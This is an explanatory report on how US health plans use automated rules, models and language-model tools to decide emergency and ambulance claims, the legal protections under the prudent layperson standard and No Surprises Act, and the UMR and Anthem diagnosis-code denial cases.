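# Automated Decisions on Emergency and Ambulance Claims in US Health Insurance: Errors, Appeals and Legal Protections

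## How does a PPO plan decide whether to pay for an emergency visit or an ambulance?

A health insurance claim is a request for payment that a hospital, doctor or ambulance company usually sends to the patient's health plan after providing care. Plans use software to process millions of claims a year. Some of that software applies fixed rules, some uses statistical models trained on earlier claims, and the newest tools read the text of medical records. Automated adjudication means using any such software to decide or recommend whether a plan pays and how much.

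Emergency claims are poorly suited to this kind of processing because the patient has to choose care before anyone knows what is causing the symptoms, while the plan decides afterwards, with the diagnosis already on the claim. For example, a member of a preferred provider organization (PPO) plan might have chest pain and call an ambulance, which takes them to an emergency room. Staff test for a heart attack, find no sign of one, and send the patient home with a diagnosis of acid reflux. The plan then receives ambulance and emergency room bills with a diagnosis that, taken alone, does not look like an emergency.

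### Who pays, and with whose money

A PPO plan contracts with a network of hospitals, doctors and other providers, who accept agreed prices. It pays more for care inside the network and less, but usually something, for care outside it. PPOs are the most common form of job-based coverage, with 50% of covered workers enrolled in one, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), an annual survey by a health policy research group. Another 12% had health maintenance organizations, which generally pay only for network care except in an emergency. Networks work best for patients who can plan ahead. Someone who calls an ambulance for chest pain does not choose the ambulance company and may have little say over the hospital.

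Even when a plan accepts a claim in full, the member normally pays part of it. The deductible is what a member pays each year before the plan starts to pay for most services. Coinsurance is the percentage the member pays after that, and a copayment is a flat fee. Among workers with a general deductible, KFF found an average deductible of $1,955 for single coverage across all plan types, and average coinsurance of 20% for a hospital admission. For example, if those terms applied to an emergency visit for which the plan recognizes a price of $3,000, a patient who had paid nothing toward the deductible that year would pay the first $1,955 plus 20% of the remaining $1,045, or $209. The patient would pay $2,164 in total, and the plan would pay $836.

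A large bill after an emergency therefore does not prove that the plan made a mistake. If the plan denies the claim, however, it pays nothing, and whatever the patient pays generally does not count toward the deductible or the plan's yearly cap on a member's costs.

Either an insurer or the employer may fund the plan. According to the policy organization Center Forward (2025), an employer with a fully insured plan buys coverage from an insurance carrier, which takes on the financial risk and sets the plan's design. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays workers' claims from its own assets and usually hires a third-party administrator to handle the network and the paperwork. KFF found that 71% of covered workers were in self-insured plans. The share was 85% at larger firms and 25% at firms with fewer than 200 workers.

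Members often cannot tell which kind of plan they have, because a well-known insurer often administers the plan and its name appears on the card either way. The distinction still affects their rights. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on private employers' benefit plans, exempts self-insured plans from most state insurance law.

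### From the emergency room to the explanation of benefits

One episode of chest pain produces several claims. The hospital bills for the room, the nursing and the tests. The emergency doctor often bills separately, and so does the ambulance company. A plan can decide each claim differently, so it may pay the hospital and refuse to pay for the ambulance.

To prepare a claim, the hospital's coders first turn the record of the visit into standard codes. Hospitals now also use AI for this work. KFF describes tools that write up a visit automatically and can assign billing codes that bring in more money, so software may shape a claim before the insurer receives it.

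The codes go onto a standard form. *Medicare Billing* (2025), a booklet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes the hospital form, which is called the UB-04 on paper and the 837I in its electronic version. Hospitals use it to bill private insurers as well as the government. Premera, a private insurer, asks for the same form, and its *UB-04 Billing* warns that the company may reject or deny a claim with required fields missing. CMS has a separate form, the CMS-1500, for doctors and suppliers. Medicare counts independent ambulance companies as suppliers. Ambulance services have their own codes, and the crew's written report normally stays with the ambulance company.

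A hospital claim carries the patient's identity and plan number, the dates, codes for the departments and procedures, a charge for each, and the diagnosis codes. It contains almost no narrative. For the chest-pain patient the division looks like this:

| | On the hospital's claim | In the medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Why the patient came | A code for chest pain | When the pain began, how it felt, whether it spread |
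| What the staff did | A code and a charge for each test | The results, and how the doctor read them |
| What the doctor concluded | A code for acid reflux | Which dangers the doctor considered and ruled out |

The two diagnosis entries are in different fields, and acid reflux is in the more prominent one. CMS's *Clarification on Patient's Reason for Visit Necessary to Capture HIPAA Compliant Fields* (2015), a set of instructions for Medicare claims, tells hospitals to report the main diagnosis "to its highest degree of certainty." If a patient comes in with a cough and the doctor finds acute bronchitis, the hospital must report bronchitis. It reports the cough only if there is no definite diagnosis. By the same logic, a hospital that follows the coding rules lists acid reflux rather than chest pain as the main diagnosis, even though acid reflux looks minor.

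The claim still records the chest pain in a separate field for the patient's reason for visit, which has room for three codes. Medicare requires hospitals to fill it in when they mark an outpatient visit as an emergency and bill for the emergency room. The field is also used outside Medicare, and X12's *Patient reason for visit*, a ruling from the organization that maintains the electronic claim format, refers hospitals to the national billing manual for when they must fill it in. A plan can therefore learn from the claim that the patient came in with chest pain, if its software uses that field.

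A three-word code contains little information about an emergency. Under the prudent layperson standard, coverage depends on what a reasonable person without medical training would have feared from the symptoms. Most of the evidence on that point, such as how severe the pain was, how suddenly it came on and what the patient told the triage nurse, is in the medical record rather than the code.

The claim then goes electronically to the plan, often through a clearinghouse, a company that checks the claim's format and passes it on. The plan's software confirms that the patient had coverage on that date. It matches each service against the plan's benefits, checks whether the hospital is in the network, and looks up how much of the deductible remains.

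The plan then runs automated tests, called edits, on the contents of the claim. An edit may catch a duplicate bill or a pair of codes that do not belong together, or it may stop an emergency claim because of its diagnosis code. A claim that passes every edit can go straight to payment. KFF notes that AI systems can help insurers sort claims and make coverage decisions, often with no person involved. When a claim fails an edit, the plan may return it to the hospital, refuse it, or send it to a claims examiner. Some claims go on to utilization review, which checks whether the care was medically necessary under the plan's definition. A clinician may never see a claim that is refused on other grounds, such as an exclusion in the plan's terms.

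Medical review requires the patient's medical record, which does not arrive with the claim. Providers have traditionally sent it by fax or mail when a plan asked for it. CMS's *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026) announced the first national standard for sending documents such as clinical notes, images and laboratory results electronically. Plans and providers have until May 2028 to comply. In the meantime, requesting a record takes both sides time, which gives a plan a reason to decide from the codes on the claim whenever it can.

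Finally, the plan pays or refuses the claim and sends the patient an explanation of benefits. It lists what the provider charged, the price the plan recognized, what the plan paid and what the patient may owe, with a brief reason for any refusal. Patients can appeal a refusal, but few do. In the Stanford policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to how hard these statements are to understand.

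### What the software takes in and what it puts out

Fixed rules are the oldest of the tools. A rule uses fields from the claim and always returns the same answer for the same fields, for example "hold the claim if the main diagnosis is on this list." A person wrote the list, and others can read it and object to it. If the rule uses only the main diagnosis, its answer for the chest-pain patient is based on acid reflux, with no information about the pain.

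Elizabeth Edwards, a lawyer at the National Health Law Program, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) that much of the harm comes from "very simple algorithms" that by some definitions are not AI. Cigna made a similar distinction when patients sued it over PxDx, a program it uses on certain claims. A company spokesperson said that PxDx does not use AI and resembles software that other insurers and CMS have used for years. Both statements may be right, but whether a program counts as AI has little bearing on whether it denies claims it should not.

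Developers train a predictive model on past claims with known outcomes, and it applies the patterns found in those claims instead of rules that people wrote. Like a rule, the model uses the codes on a claim, often along with the patient's or provider's history. It then calculates a score, such as the probability that the claim is fraudulent or that the plan is about to overpay. The score affects the claim only if the plan has set a cutoff and decided what happens to claims that cross it. Some insurers said they were exploring models that flag claims at risk of overpayment or underpayment for a person to review, according to *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators.

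However, Mello and colleagues warn that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions treats the past denials as correct. If a plan has refused many emergency visits that ended in a diagnosis of acid reflux, and hardly anyone appealed, a model trained on those files will score the next such visit as one to refuse.

Language models take in text, such as the nurse's notes, the doctor's account or a scanned ambulance report, and produce a summary, a list of extracted facts, a draft letter or a recommendation. They can therefore use what the patient said about the pain, which a rule or a score built on claim codes leaves out. But the plan must first obtain the record, and the output can contain mistakes, including invented details. One insurer reported in the NAIC survey that a tool may extract information from scanned clinical documents for prior authorization, the approval some plans require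 before care, and that clinicians must still check the result. Mello and colleagues worry that a reviewer who starts from a machine's summary may already have an idea of the "right" answer before opening the file.

A plan can use these tools in sequence, with a rule stopping the claim, a model setting its priority for human review, and a language model preparing the file. A reviewer who then approves a denial may have had little part in choosing the claim or the evidence.

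### How many insurers use AI

The best available count of health insurers using AI comes from the same commissioners' survey. Sixteen states used their legal authority over insurers to require answers by January 22, 2025. They chose large companies, which the regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), defines as those with more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023 or a significant share of a market in one of the sixteen states. Of the 93 companies that responded, 78 (84%) said they used AI or machine learning.

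The 84% includes insurers that use AI for any purpose, even advertising. The NAIC report shows that 31 of the 93 insurers, or a third, were actually using AI for claims adjudication in early 2025. Other published percentages are based on the same answers. Humphreys reports 62%, which matches 31 of the 50 insurers that either had such AI or planned to. Mello and colleagues give 44%, which fits the 41 insurers that had it or expected to have it within a year.

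The survey also used an odd definition of AI, which excluded standard algorithms that follow preset steps but included generalized linear models, a statistical method that long predates the current wave of AI. A plan that stopped the chest-pain claim with a simple list of diagnosis codes could truthfully have answered that it used no AI.

The survey also covered only fully insured business, not the plans that insurers administer for self-insured employers. Most covered workers are in self-insured plans, according to KFF. Insurers may well use the same software for both, but the survey data don't show whether they do.

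The survey asked companies what share of their algorithms ran without human intervention. Of 84 responses, 54 were zero, 21 were 5%, and two were 75%. These mostly low figures sound reassuring but are hard to use, because they count algorithms, and a single algorithm may process millions of claims. One company called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether it should count decisions by number or by impact.

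Nine of the 76 individual-market companies surveyed were using, planning or exploring AI that reviews prior authorization requests for denial, and four of those had it in production. The survey's questions on claims adjudication covered coding, eligibility, accident liability and price negotiations with out-of-network providers. They did not cover how many claims the software denied after the patient had received care, or how many of those denials were wrong.

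## What must a plan cover in an emergency?

Federal law defines an emergency by what the patient had reason to fear, not by the diagnosis. *Surprise Billing and Transparency Requirements* (eCFR, 2021), the government's online copy of part 149 of title 45 of the federal regulations, currently defines an emergency medical condition as one that produces "acute symptoms of sufficient severity (including severe pain)" that a prudent layperson could reasonably expect serious harm without immediate care. Any plan that covers emergency room care must apply this test.

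### Symptoms, knowledge and harm

Whether a condition qualifies as an emergency depends on its symptoms. Acid reflux that feels like a heart attack can qualify, but a far more dangerous condition, such as a tumor, does not if it causes no symptoms. Severe pain is only one example of an acute symptom, and the definition includes mental health conditions and substance use disorders. In the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2021), the Departments of Health and Human Services, Labor and the Treasury, which wrote the rules together, told plans not to require that symptoms came on suddenly or set a time limit between the first symptoms and the visit. Someone who has chest pain overnight and waits until morning to go to the hospital keeps the same protection.

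The regulation's test is what a prudent person with "an average knowledge of health and medicine" could reasonably expect. It does not require patients to suspect reflux from their symptoms, as a cardiologist might. CMS's *No Surprises Act Overview of Key Consumer Protections* (2023), a guide for consumer advocates, paraphrases the test as whether patients believe they need immediate care. The regulation's actual standard is harder to meet for a patient whose fear was sincere but far-fetched.

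The feared harm must be serious jeopardy to the person's health (or, in pregnancy, to the health of the woman or her unborn child), serious impairment of bodily functions, or serious dysfunction of an organ or body part. The word "could" means that patients do not have to show that the harm was probable or that it happened. Most people know that chest pain can mean a heart attack. In the earlier example, the clear heart test and the reflux diagnosis came after the decision to call for help, so they do not settle whether the patient had an emergency.

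### From Maryland to federal law

The prudent layperson standard grew out of a dispute over payment. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), which requires hospitals to examine anyone who comes to the emergency room and to stabilize those who need it, whether or not they can pay. According to *Prudent Layperson Standard in Emergency Medicine Under Attack* (Cirillo, 2017), insurers realized that hospitals could no longer turn patients away and took advantage by requiring patients to get approval before going and refusing to pay afterwards if the final diagnosis looked minor.

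ACEP Now, the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, described a 44-year-old Illinois man with chest pain and shortness of breath who called his plan for advance approval to go to the emergency room. The representative told him not to "worry about it." An hour later an ambulance took him to the hospital, where he died of a heart attack.

In 1992 David Davis, a Maryland emergency physician who was studying law, came across the idea of the prudent layperson in a consumer protection case. According to Cirillo, the precedent protected injured consumers who had used a product as a prudent layperson would, even if the product was not originally meant for that use. Davis took the idea to the college, and in 1993 Maryland became the first state to apply it to emergency visits. This history comes from the doctors' side. Cirillo sat on the college's board and openly says the standard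 also gives hospitals and emergency physicians "the assurance of payment."

Denials continued after the law passed. Relias Media's *MD providers protest HMOs' disregard for prudent layperson law* reports that emergency physicians representing 13 Maryland hospitals filed a complaint with the state insurance commissioner, alleging that health maintenance organizations were illegally refusing claims the 1993 law protected.

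Other states followed Maryland, and Congress extended the standard to Medicare plans and Medicaid managed care in 1997. President Clinton extended it to federal health plans by executive order in 1998. By 2017, 47 states had some version of the standard, all except Mississippi, New Hampshire and Wyoming (ACEP Now, 2017). But ERISA prevented these state laws from applying to most self-insured employer plans. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 closed most of that gap by making the standard a federal requirement for employer plans as well.

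The No Surprises Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, kept these protections and added limits on what patients pay out of network. It also covers "grandfathered" plans, older plans that were exempt from some of the 2010 requirements. The new rules apply to plan years beginning on or after January 1, 2022.

### What the plan has to do

A plan cannot require prior authorization for emergency services, even at an out-of-network hospital. If its software rejects an emergency claim because the authorization field is empty, the plan is imposing that prohibited requirement.

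The plan must also cover emergency care whether or not the hospital or doctor is in its network. This matters even to patients who choose an in-network hospital, because the doctors who work there may have no contract with the plan. The departments cited a study of a large commercial insurer's claims from 2010 to 2016, in which more than 39% of emergency visits to in-network hospitals led to an out-of-network bill. The average potential surprise bill rose from $220 to $628 over those years.

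The patient's share of the cost of out-of-network emergency care cannot exceed what it would have been in network. If the plan charges 20% coinsurance inside the network and 40% outside, the patient pays 20%. This payment also counts toward the plan's in-network deductible and yearly cap on patient costs.

Finally, the hospital and doctors cannot "balance bill" the patient, which means charging more than the patient's normal share to recover what the plan did not pay. This rule binds the providers rather than the plan. A separate provision applies the same ban to air ambulances, but not to ground ambulances.

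Protected emergency services include the screening examination and related tests, even if they find nothing serious. They also include the treatment needed to stabilize the patient, in any department of the hospital. Care after stabilization is usually protected too. An out-of-network provider can ask a stabilized patient to waive the protection in writing, but only if the patient is fit to consent and could travel a reasonable distance to an available in-network provider by ordinary transport or non-emergency medical transport. In an example from CMS, a skier has surgery for leg fractures at an out-of-network hospital and signs a waiver because he would rather stay there. His consent is invalid because he could only have moved safely by ambulance, so the hospital cannot bill him for the balance.

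### Denying a claim on its diagnosis code

A plan has to cover emergency services "without limiting what constitutes an emergency medical condition" solely on the basis of diagnosis codes. The departments explained that they wrote this rule because they knew some plans were automatically refusing claims from a list of final diagnoses, and considering the patient's symptoms only if the patient appealed.

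The departments concluded that this practice violates both the No Surprises Act and the Affordable Care Act. A later review does not correct the violation, even if the plan avoids calling that review an appeal. The plan must consider the individual case before it first denies the claim, using "all pertinent documentation" and focusing on the symptoms the patient arrived with. Groom's *Surprise Tri Agencies Meet Deadline with First Set of Surprise Billing Rules* (2022), a law firm's analysis, notes that the industry sometimes calls such a list a "True ER" list, and that the rule made the Labor Department's existing position a regulation. The department has since sued UMR, a large third-party administrator, over denials of this kind.

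The rule bars a plan from refusing a claim "solely" on the basis of diagnosis codes, so a plan may still use a list of codes to approve claims automatically or to select claims for closer review. Adding a second code probably does not help a plan justify a refusal much, because the regulation refers to diagnosis codes in general, not only final ones, and the patient's reason for visit also reaches the plan as a diagnosis code. A program that compared "chest pain" with "acid reflux" and then refused the claim would still be deciding from codes alone, without considering the documentation the departments expect a plan to consider.

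A plan has 30 days to pay an out-of-network emergency claim or send a notice of denial, but the clock starts only once the plan has the information it needs to decide. The Department of Labor's *FAQs about Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 Implementation Part 62* calls a claim with that information a "clean claim." The deadline therefore does not force a plan to decide before it has the medical record.

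The regulation itself bans code-only limits, but the instruction to review each case before the first denial comes from the departments' explanation, which carries less weight in court. The emergency coverage rule also does not require the reviewer to be a doctor, or even a human, which leaves open whether a plan could comply by using a language model that reads the nurse's notes.

### Which plans, and what they can still dispute

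The Act protects PPO members in employer plans, whether fully insured or self-insured, and in individual policies, state and local government plans, and university student plans. Workers get the same federal emergency protections even if they don't know which kind of employer plan they have. State law mainly affects the price. If a state has its own method for setting out-of-network payments, that method applies to fully insured plans, and to self-insured plans only if the state lets them join and they choose to.

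The Act does not cover short-term insurance, retiree-only plans, or policies that pay only for accidents or a particular disease. It also does not cover Medicare (including Medicare Advantage) or Medicaid, which have their own rules against balance billing.

A covered plan can still argue that the symptoms did not meet the standard, as long as it has reviewed them. It can apply its normal deductible and coinsurance, enforce a lawful waiting period for new members, and determine whether another insurer should pay first. It cannot use a general exclusion to deny emergency care. The departments had seen plans refuse emergency care for pregnant dependents because the plans excluded maternity care for dependents, and they prohibited this.

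If a plan and an out-of-network provider cannot agree on a price, an independent arbitrator chooses the amount, and the result generally does not change what the patient owes. Tradeoffs' *Doctors Hated the No Surprises Act* (2026) reports that the law has shielded patients from surprise bills, but that some doctors have used it to charge insurers far more than before, which helps push up premiums. The departments issued new rules for these disputes in May 2026. According to Sidley's *U.S. Government Finalizes No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Rule* (2026), the rules did not change which care the Act covers or how plans calculate the benchmark price. They do affect claims software, because they require plans to use standard codes to tell an out-of-network provider whether a claim falls under the Act.

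### What the patient owes

The patient's share depends on the "recognized amount" defined in the regulation. Unless a state method applies, this is the lower of the provider's charge and the qualifying payment amount, which is generally the plan's median contracted rate for the same service in the same region on January 31, 2019, adjusted for inflation. If the final payment to the hospital is higher than the recognized amount, the plan covers the difference.

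In the departments' example, a patient has a $1,500 deductible and has paid nothing toward it. The recognized amount for an out-of-network emergency visit is $1,000, and the final price is $1,500. The patient pays $1,000, and the plan pays the other $500 even though the patient has not met the deductible.

The same method applies to the chest-pain patient, whose plan has a $1,955 deductible and 20% coinsurance. Suppose an out-of-network hospital charges $8,000, the recognized amount is $3,000, and the plan and hospital settle on $4,000. The patient pays $2,164, as in the earlier example of a $3,000 visit. The plan pays $1,836, and the hospital has to give up the other $4,000 of its charge.

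If the plan decides that the visit was not an emergency, it may refuse to pay anything. A PPO usually covers some out-of-network care, so it may instead process the visit under its ordinary out-of-network terms. CMS notes that plans then often base the patient's share on a "usual and customary rate," and that the provider may be able to bill the patient for the rest of its charge. Suppose this rate is also $3,000, the out-of-network deductible is the same $1,955, and out-of-network coinsurance is 40%. The patient's share is $1,955 plus 40% of the remaining $1,045, or $2,373, and the hospital can add a balance bill of $5,000.

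| How the plan treats the $8,000 visit | Patient could owe, nothing yet paid toward deductible | Patient could owe, deductible already met |
|---|---|---|
| Pays it correctly as an emergency | $2,164 | $600 |
| Pays it as ordinary out-of-network care | $7,373 | $6,200 |
| Refuses it entirely | $8,000 | $8,000 |

On these figures, a wrongful refusal costs the patient an extra $5,836 if they had paid nothing toward the deductible, and $7,400 if they had already met it. The second patient loses more because the plan should have paid most of the bill. These amounts include only the hospital's bill, not the doctor's or the ambulance company's.

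However, the patient may not legally owe the larger sums. Under eCFR's *Balance billing in cases of emergency services*, the ban protects patients who receive emergency services that their plan covers, for an emergency medical condition. Whether the chest pain was such a condition depends on the symptoms, not on the plan's opinion of them, so a patient whose claim was wrongly refused has a strong argument that the ban applied. But because the plan denied the claim as a non-emergency, the hospital's billing office is likely to bill the patient on that basis. The patient faces a demand for $8,000 until the plan's decision is reversed.

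## How do lists of diagnosis codes get emergency claims wrong?

A plan can deny the chest-pain patient's claim without anyone reading about the chest pain. The most detailed public account of how this can happen comes from the Labor Department's 2023 lawsuit against UMR, a third-party administrator owned by UnitedHealth Group. UMR denied the allegations and the case settled in 2025, so no court decided whether the government had described the procedure correctly.

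### The two lists at UMR

According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023), UMR kept two lists of diagnosis codes that it accepted as emergencies, "True ER" and "Sudden and Severe," and used one or the other for each plan. UMR compared each emergency claim's diagnosis codes with the plan's list. It approved the claim if at least one code matched and otherwise denied it without considering any other information.

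The department alleged that UMR used the two lists for about 371 of the at least 2,136 plans in the suit. News reports often give the larger number for the emergency denials, but it comes from a second practice in the suit, UMR's refusal of claims for urine drug tests.

Employers had no say in the lists and did not see them. In their plan documents, they had promised workers coverage of emergency services under the prudent layperson standard, which is based on symptoms, but their administrator applied a test based on diagnosis codes.

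The denial notices made this hard to discover. Each used one of two standard messages to the effect that the plan excluded the treatment or service, and referred the member to the exclusions in the benefit booklet. The department alleged that the plans had no exclusion for emergency care, so a member who checked the booklet would have found nothing to explain the denial. The notices also left out the prudent layperson standard and did not list what further information could change the decision. A patient who reads that the plan excludes the treatment has little reason to send in the triage nurse's notes, because nothing in the notice shows that the dispute is about symptoms.

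UMR did consider further information if a member appealed. Members could appeal in writing or by phoning customer service, but according to the department, UMR never told them they could phone.

### The legal arguments

ERISA treats a company that controls decisions about a plan's benefits as a fiduciary, so the company must act prudently and in the members' interests. The department argued that UMR broke this duty by denying claims on codes alone and ignoring the plan documents. It also argued that UMR violated the Affordable Care Act's emergency standard, which ERISA incorporates, and the federal rules on denial notices. Those rules require a plan to give the specific reason for a denial and the plan provision it is based on. If the plan relied on an internal guideline, it must disclose the guideline or offer a free copy.

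The U.S. Department of Labor and UMR disputed whether UMR was a fiduciary. Some of UMR's contracts gave it authority over both first decisions and appeals, but others stated that it was a fiduciary only when it decided an appeal. Under those terms, UMR would have owed no fiduciary duty when it made first decisions, which is when it used the lists. The department argued that UMR's actual control over claims made it a fiduciary whatever the contract said. The parties' *FRCP 26(f) Joint Discovery Plan and Preliminary Pretrial Conference Report* (2023) listed UMR's fiduciary status as a question for trial.

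In its motion to dismiss, UMR (2023) argued that the department could not make it reopen old denials because Congress had given only members the right to sue for unpaid benefits. It did not address whether the lists were lawful. It added that some members had nothing to gain because no one had ever billed them, and that any new payments would come out of the employers' plans. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Acting Secretary's Response to Defendant UMR, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2023) replied that UMR could then answer fully for its past denials only if each affected member of thousands of plans brought a separate claim. Few people would sue over a single emergency bill, so the department's point matters in practice even if UMR was right about the statute. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists no ruling on the motion.

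### What the settlement paid and changed

The judge approved the settlement in March 2025. The *Consent Order and Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 2025) requires payments of at least $20.25 million for emergency and drug-test claims combined, without dividing the sum between them.

For emergency claims, the remedy depended on whether the employer was still a UMR client. If it was, UMR had 210 days to reprocess the denied claims and pay the hospital or doctor under the plan's terms. It also had to ask providers to pass the money on to patients who had already paid. If the employer had left UMR, members had to apply within 165 days with proof of what they had paid, and could recover at most $353.22 per claim. That maximum would return about 6% of the extra $5,836 that a wrongful refusal cost the chest-pain patient in the earlier example.

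For drug tests, UMR had to send $68.85 per claim automatically, and up to $103.27 more to members who could prove they had paid more. *UMR Mailing Regarding UDS Claim Settlement*, a notice from the national association of rural electric cooperatives (NRECA), describes letters and checks for about 8,400 claims from 4,800 members of one plan, apparently all for drug tests.

Most of this money came from UMR's client plans, because the order lets UMR charge the payments to them. UMR must still cover the administrative costs and make sure that the total reaches the minimum. Charging the plans makes some sense, since they owed the benefits and had kept the money, but it means that the settlement cost UMR much less than the headline figure. The order also sets a civil penalty of 10% of the drug-test payments, but no penalty on the emergency payments.

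UMR stated in the order that it no longer used the emergency lists. It promised not to use them again unless the law changes to allow it, and to give the U.S. Department of Labor 60 days' notice if it believes the law has changed. It did not admit wrongdoing. The department noted in its *Acting Secretary of Labor's Memorandum of Law* (2025) that UMR's consent to the order did not mean it agreed with everything the department had said. UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune, for *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial of certain medical* (2025), that the case involved "administrative processes that are no longer in place." Its insurance arm had used the same words to BenefitsPRO soon after the department sued.

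Neither the complaint nor the order gives the number of emergency visits that UMR refused or the share it should have paid. The closest evidence concerns the drug tests. The department alleged that UMR denied every claim for these tests from August 2015 to August 2018, then began to allow those from emergency settings because it had found that 98% of denials for tests in emergency rooms were overturned on appeal. That rate may not hold for emergency visits, and people who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't.

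### Anthem's list and Virginia's list

UMR's lists named the diagnoses that counted as emergencies, and UMR automatically denied claims with any other code. The US diagnosis system has tens of thousands of codes, and any emergency code missing from such a list leads to wrongful denials. In 2017 Anthem, another large insurer, instead listed the diagnoses it considered non-emergencies. It sent claims with those codes to a physician for review and could then deny them.

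Anthem's policy began in Georgia, Missouri and Kentucky and spread in 2018 to New Hampshire, Indiana and Ohio, according to Chou, Gondi and colleagues (2018) in *Analysis of a Commercial Insurance Policy to Deny Coverage for Emergency Department Visits*. Anthem exempted children under 15, travelers, and people more than 15 miles from an urgent care center. It also exempted patients who arrived by ambulance or on a weekend, had a CT or MRI scan, received intravenous fluids or medication, or were admitted to the hospital.

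Senator Claire McCaskill of Missouri investigated whether Anthem's policy violated the prudent layperson standard. Her office found that Anthem reviewed 10% to 20% of emergency visits and denied 4% to 7%, according to Chou and colleagues. Fewer than half of the visits the list selected were denied, which Chou and colleagues take as a sign that the list was inaccurate. It could also mean that the reviewers were doing their job, since a screening list is supposed to select more claims than the plan denies. If Anthem had denied every claim its list selected, as UMR allegedly did with claims that failed its test, it would have denied more than twice as many visits.

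Emergency physicians sued over the policy in Georgia. A lower court dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2020, and the U.S. Department of Labor later cited the appeals court's decision in its suit against UMR. The 2021 federal rules still allow insurers to use a list of diagnosis codes if they use it only to select claims for review.

Virginia's Medicaid program used a list of 790 diagnoses to set how much it paid for emergency visits, not whether it covered them. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Insurer Classification of Nonemergent Pediatric Emergency Department Visits* explains that the policy lets the private companies that manage Medicaid cut an emergency clinician's payment to the lowest billing level. The visit stays covered, so the clinician loses money before the patient does. However, like the other two policies, this one uses the final diagnosis to determine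 whether the patient needed emergency care.

### How often do minor and serious cases start with the same symptom?

These lists would be accurate if patients with minor diagnoses had symptoms they could recognize as minor. Researchers have tested this with the National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey, a federal sample of emergency room records that includes both the patient's stated reason for coming and the final diagnosis.

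Raven, Lowe and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Presenting Complaint vs Discharge Diagnosis for Identifying "Nonemergency" Emergency Department Visits*, sorted visits from the 2009 survey with a method developed at New York University. The method gives each final diagnosis a probability of being, for example, a non-emergency or a problem that a primary care doctor could treat. Only 6.3% of visits ended in a diagnosis that they classed as treatable in primary care. But 88.7% of all emergency visits began with the same complaints as those visits, and 12.5% of the visits in this larger group led to a hospital admission.

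Chou and colleagues applied the same idea to Anthem's list. Their data covered 28,304 visits from 2011 to 2015 by privately insured patients aged 15 to 64, in all types of plan. About 35.5% of the visits had a diagnosis on the list Anthem published for Indiana. After the researchers applied the exceptions they could identify in the data, 15.7% of visits remained, which would be about 4.6 million a year if every private insurer had adopted the policy.

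Of the visits that Anthem could have denied, 39.7% involved what the researchers called emergency-level care. A visit met this definition if triage staff classed it as urgent or emergent, if the patient had two or more diagnostic tests, or if the hospital admitted or transferred the patient. Triage staff had classed about a quarter of the deniable visits as urgent or emergent on arrival, before anyone knew the diagnosis.

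Finally, they collected the symptoms behind the deniable visits. They grouped similar diagnoses and kept a symptom if it appeared in at least two visits in the same group. In the tonsillitis group, for instance, sore throat counted because 23 of 30 patients had come in with one, but fever did not because it appeared only once. Patients with one of the resulting symptoms made 87.9% of all visits in the study. Hospitals admitted or transferred 9.7% of them, and 2.0% needed critical care, an operating room or a cardiac catheterization laboratory.

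| Main symptom on arrival | Visits that Anthem's policy could deny | Visits ending in admission or transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 3.9% | 26.5% |
| Shortness of breath | 6.7% | 26.0% |
| Abdominal pain | 4.3% | 15.9% |
| Headache | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Back pain | 29.0% | 3.3% |

Privately insured adults who went to the emergency room with chest pain were almost seven times as likely to need a hospital bed or a transfer as to have a claim that Anthem could deny. Even among the chest-pain visits with claims it could deny, about three quarters had involved emergency-level care.

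The 87.9% figure depends partly on how the researchers counted symptoms. It fell to 74.7% when they required a symptom to appear in five visits instead of two. The symptom categories are also broad. "Chest pain" covers both a brief twinge and crushing pain, so some patients might have been able to tell that their problem was minor.

The 39.7% figure is not an error rate for Anthem's list either, because it is based on the care the hospital gave, while the legal standard depends on what the patient could reasonably have feared. A patient with frightening symptoms may need only one test, and a cautious doctor may order two for a minor complaint. No one has measured how many of these visits met the legal standard, which would require a reviewer to read each record.

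More recent data support the same conclusion. Giannouchos, Ukert and Wright (2024), in *Concordance in Medical Urgency Classification of Discharge Diagnoses and Reasons for Visit*, studied 27,068 adult visits from 2018 and 2019. They scored each final diagnosis with an updated version of the New York University method, then gave each reason for visit the average score of the diagnoses received by patients who came in for that reason. They could place 53.9% of visits in one category of urgency with at least 75% probability using the diagnosis, but only 12.4% using the reason for visit.

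Some of that difference comes from the method itself, because an average of many diagnoses will nearly always look less certain than one of them. Still, the gap is large for strokes and heart attacks. The method rates all of them as needing emergency care, but when Giannouchos and colleagues scored the same visits by the symptom the patient arrived with, the average probability was only 47.0%. A symptom with an ambiguous score can therefore be caused by a heart attack.

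### Why a better list would not solve the problem

The complaint does not include UMR's codes, but assume that heart attack was on the list and acid reflux was not. Under the alleged procedure, UMR would deny the chest-pain patient's claim because the hospital reported acid reflux, and the patient would receive a notice that the plan excludes the treatment. If the heart test had been positive, the claim would have carried a heart attack code and UMR would have paid. The patient knew the same things before calling the ambulance in both cases, which differ only in the result of a test that the patient went to the hospital to get.

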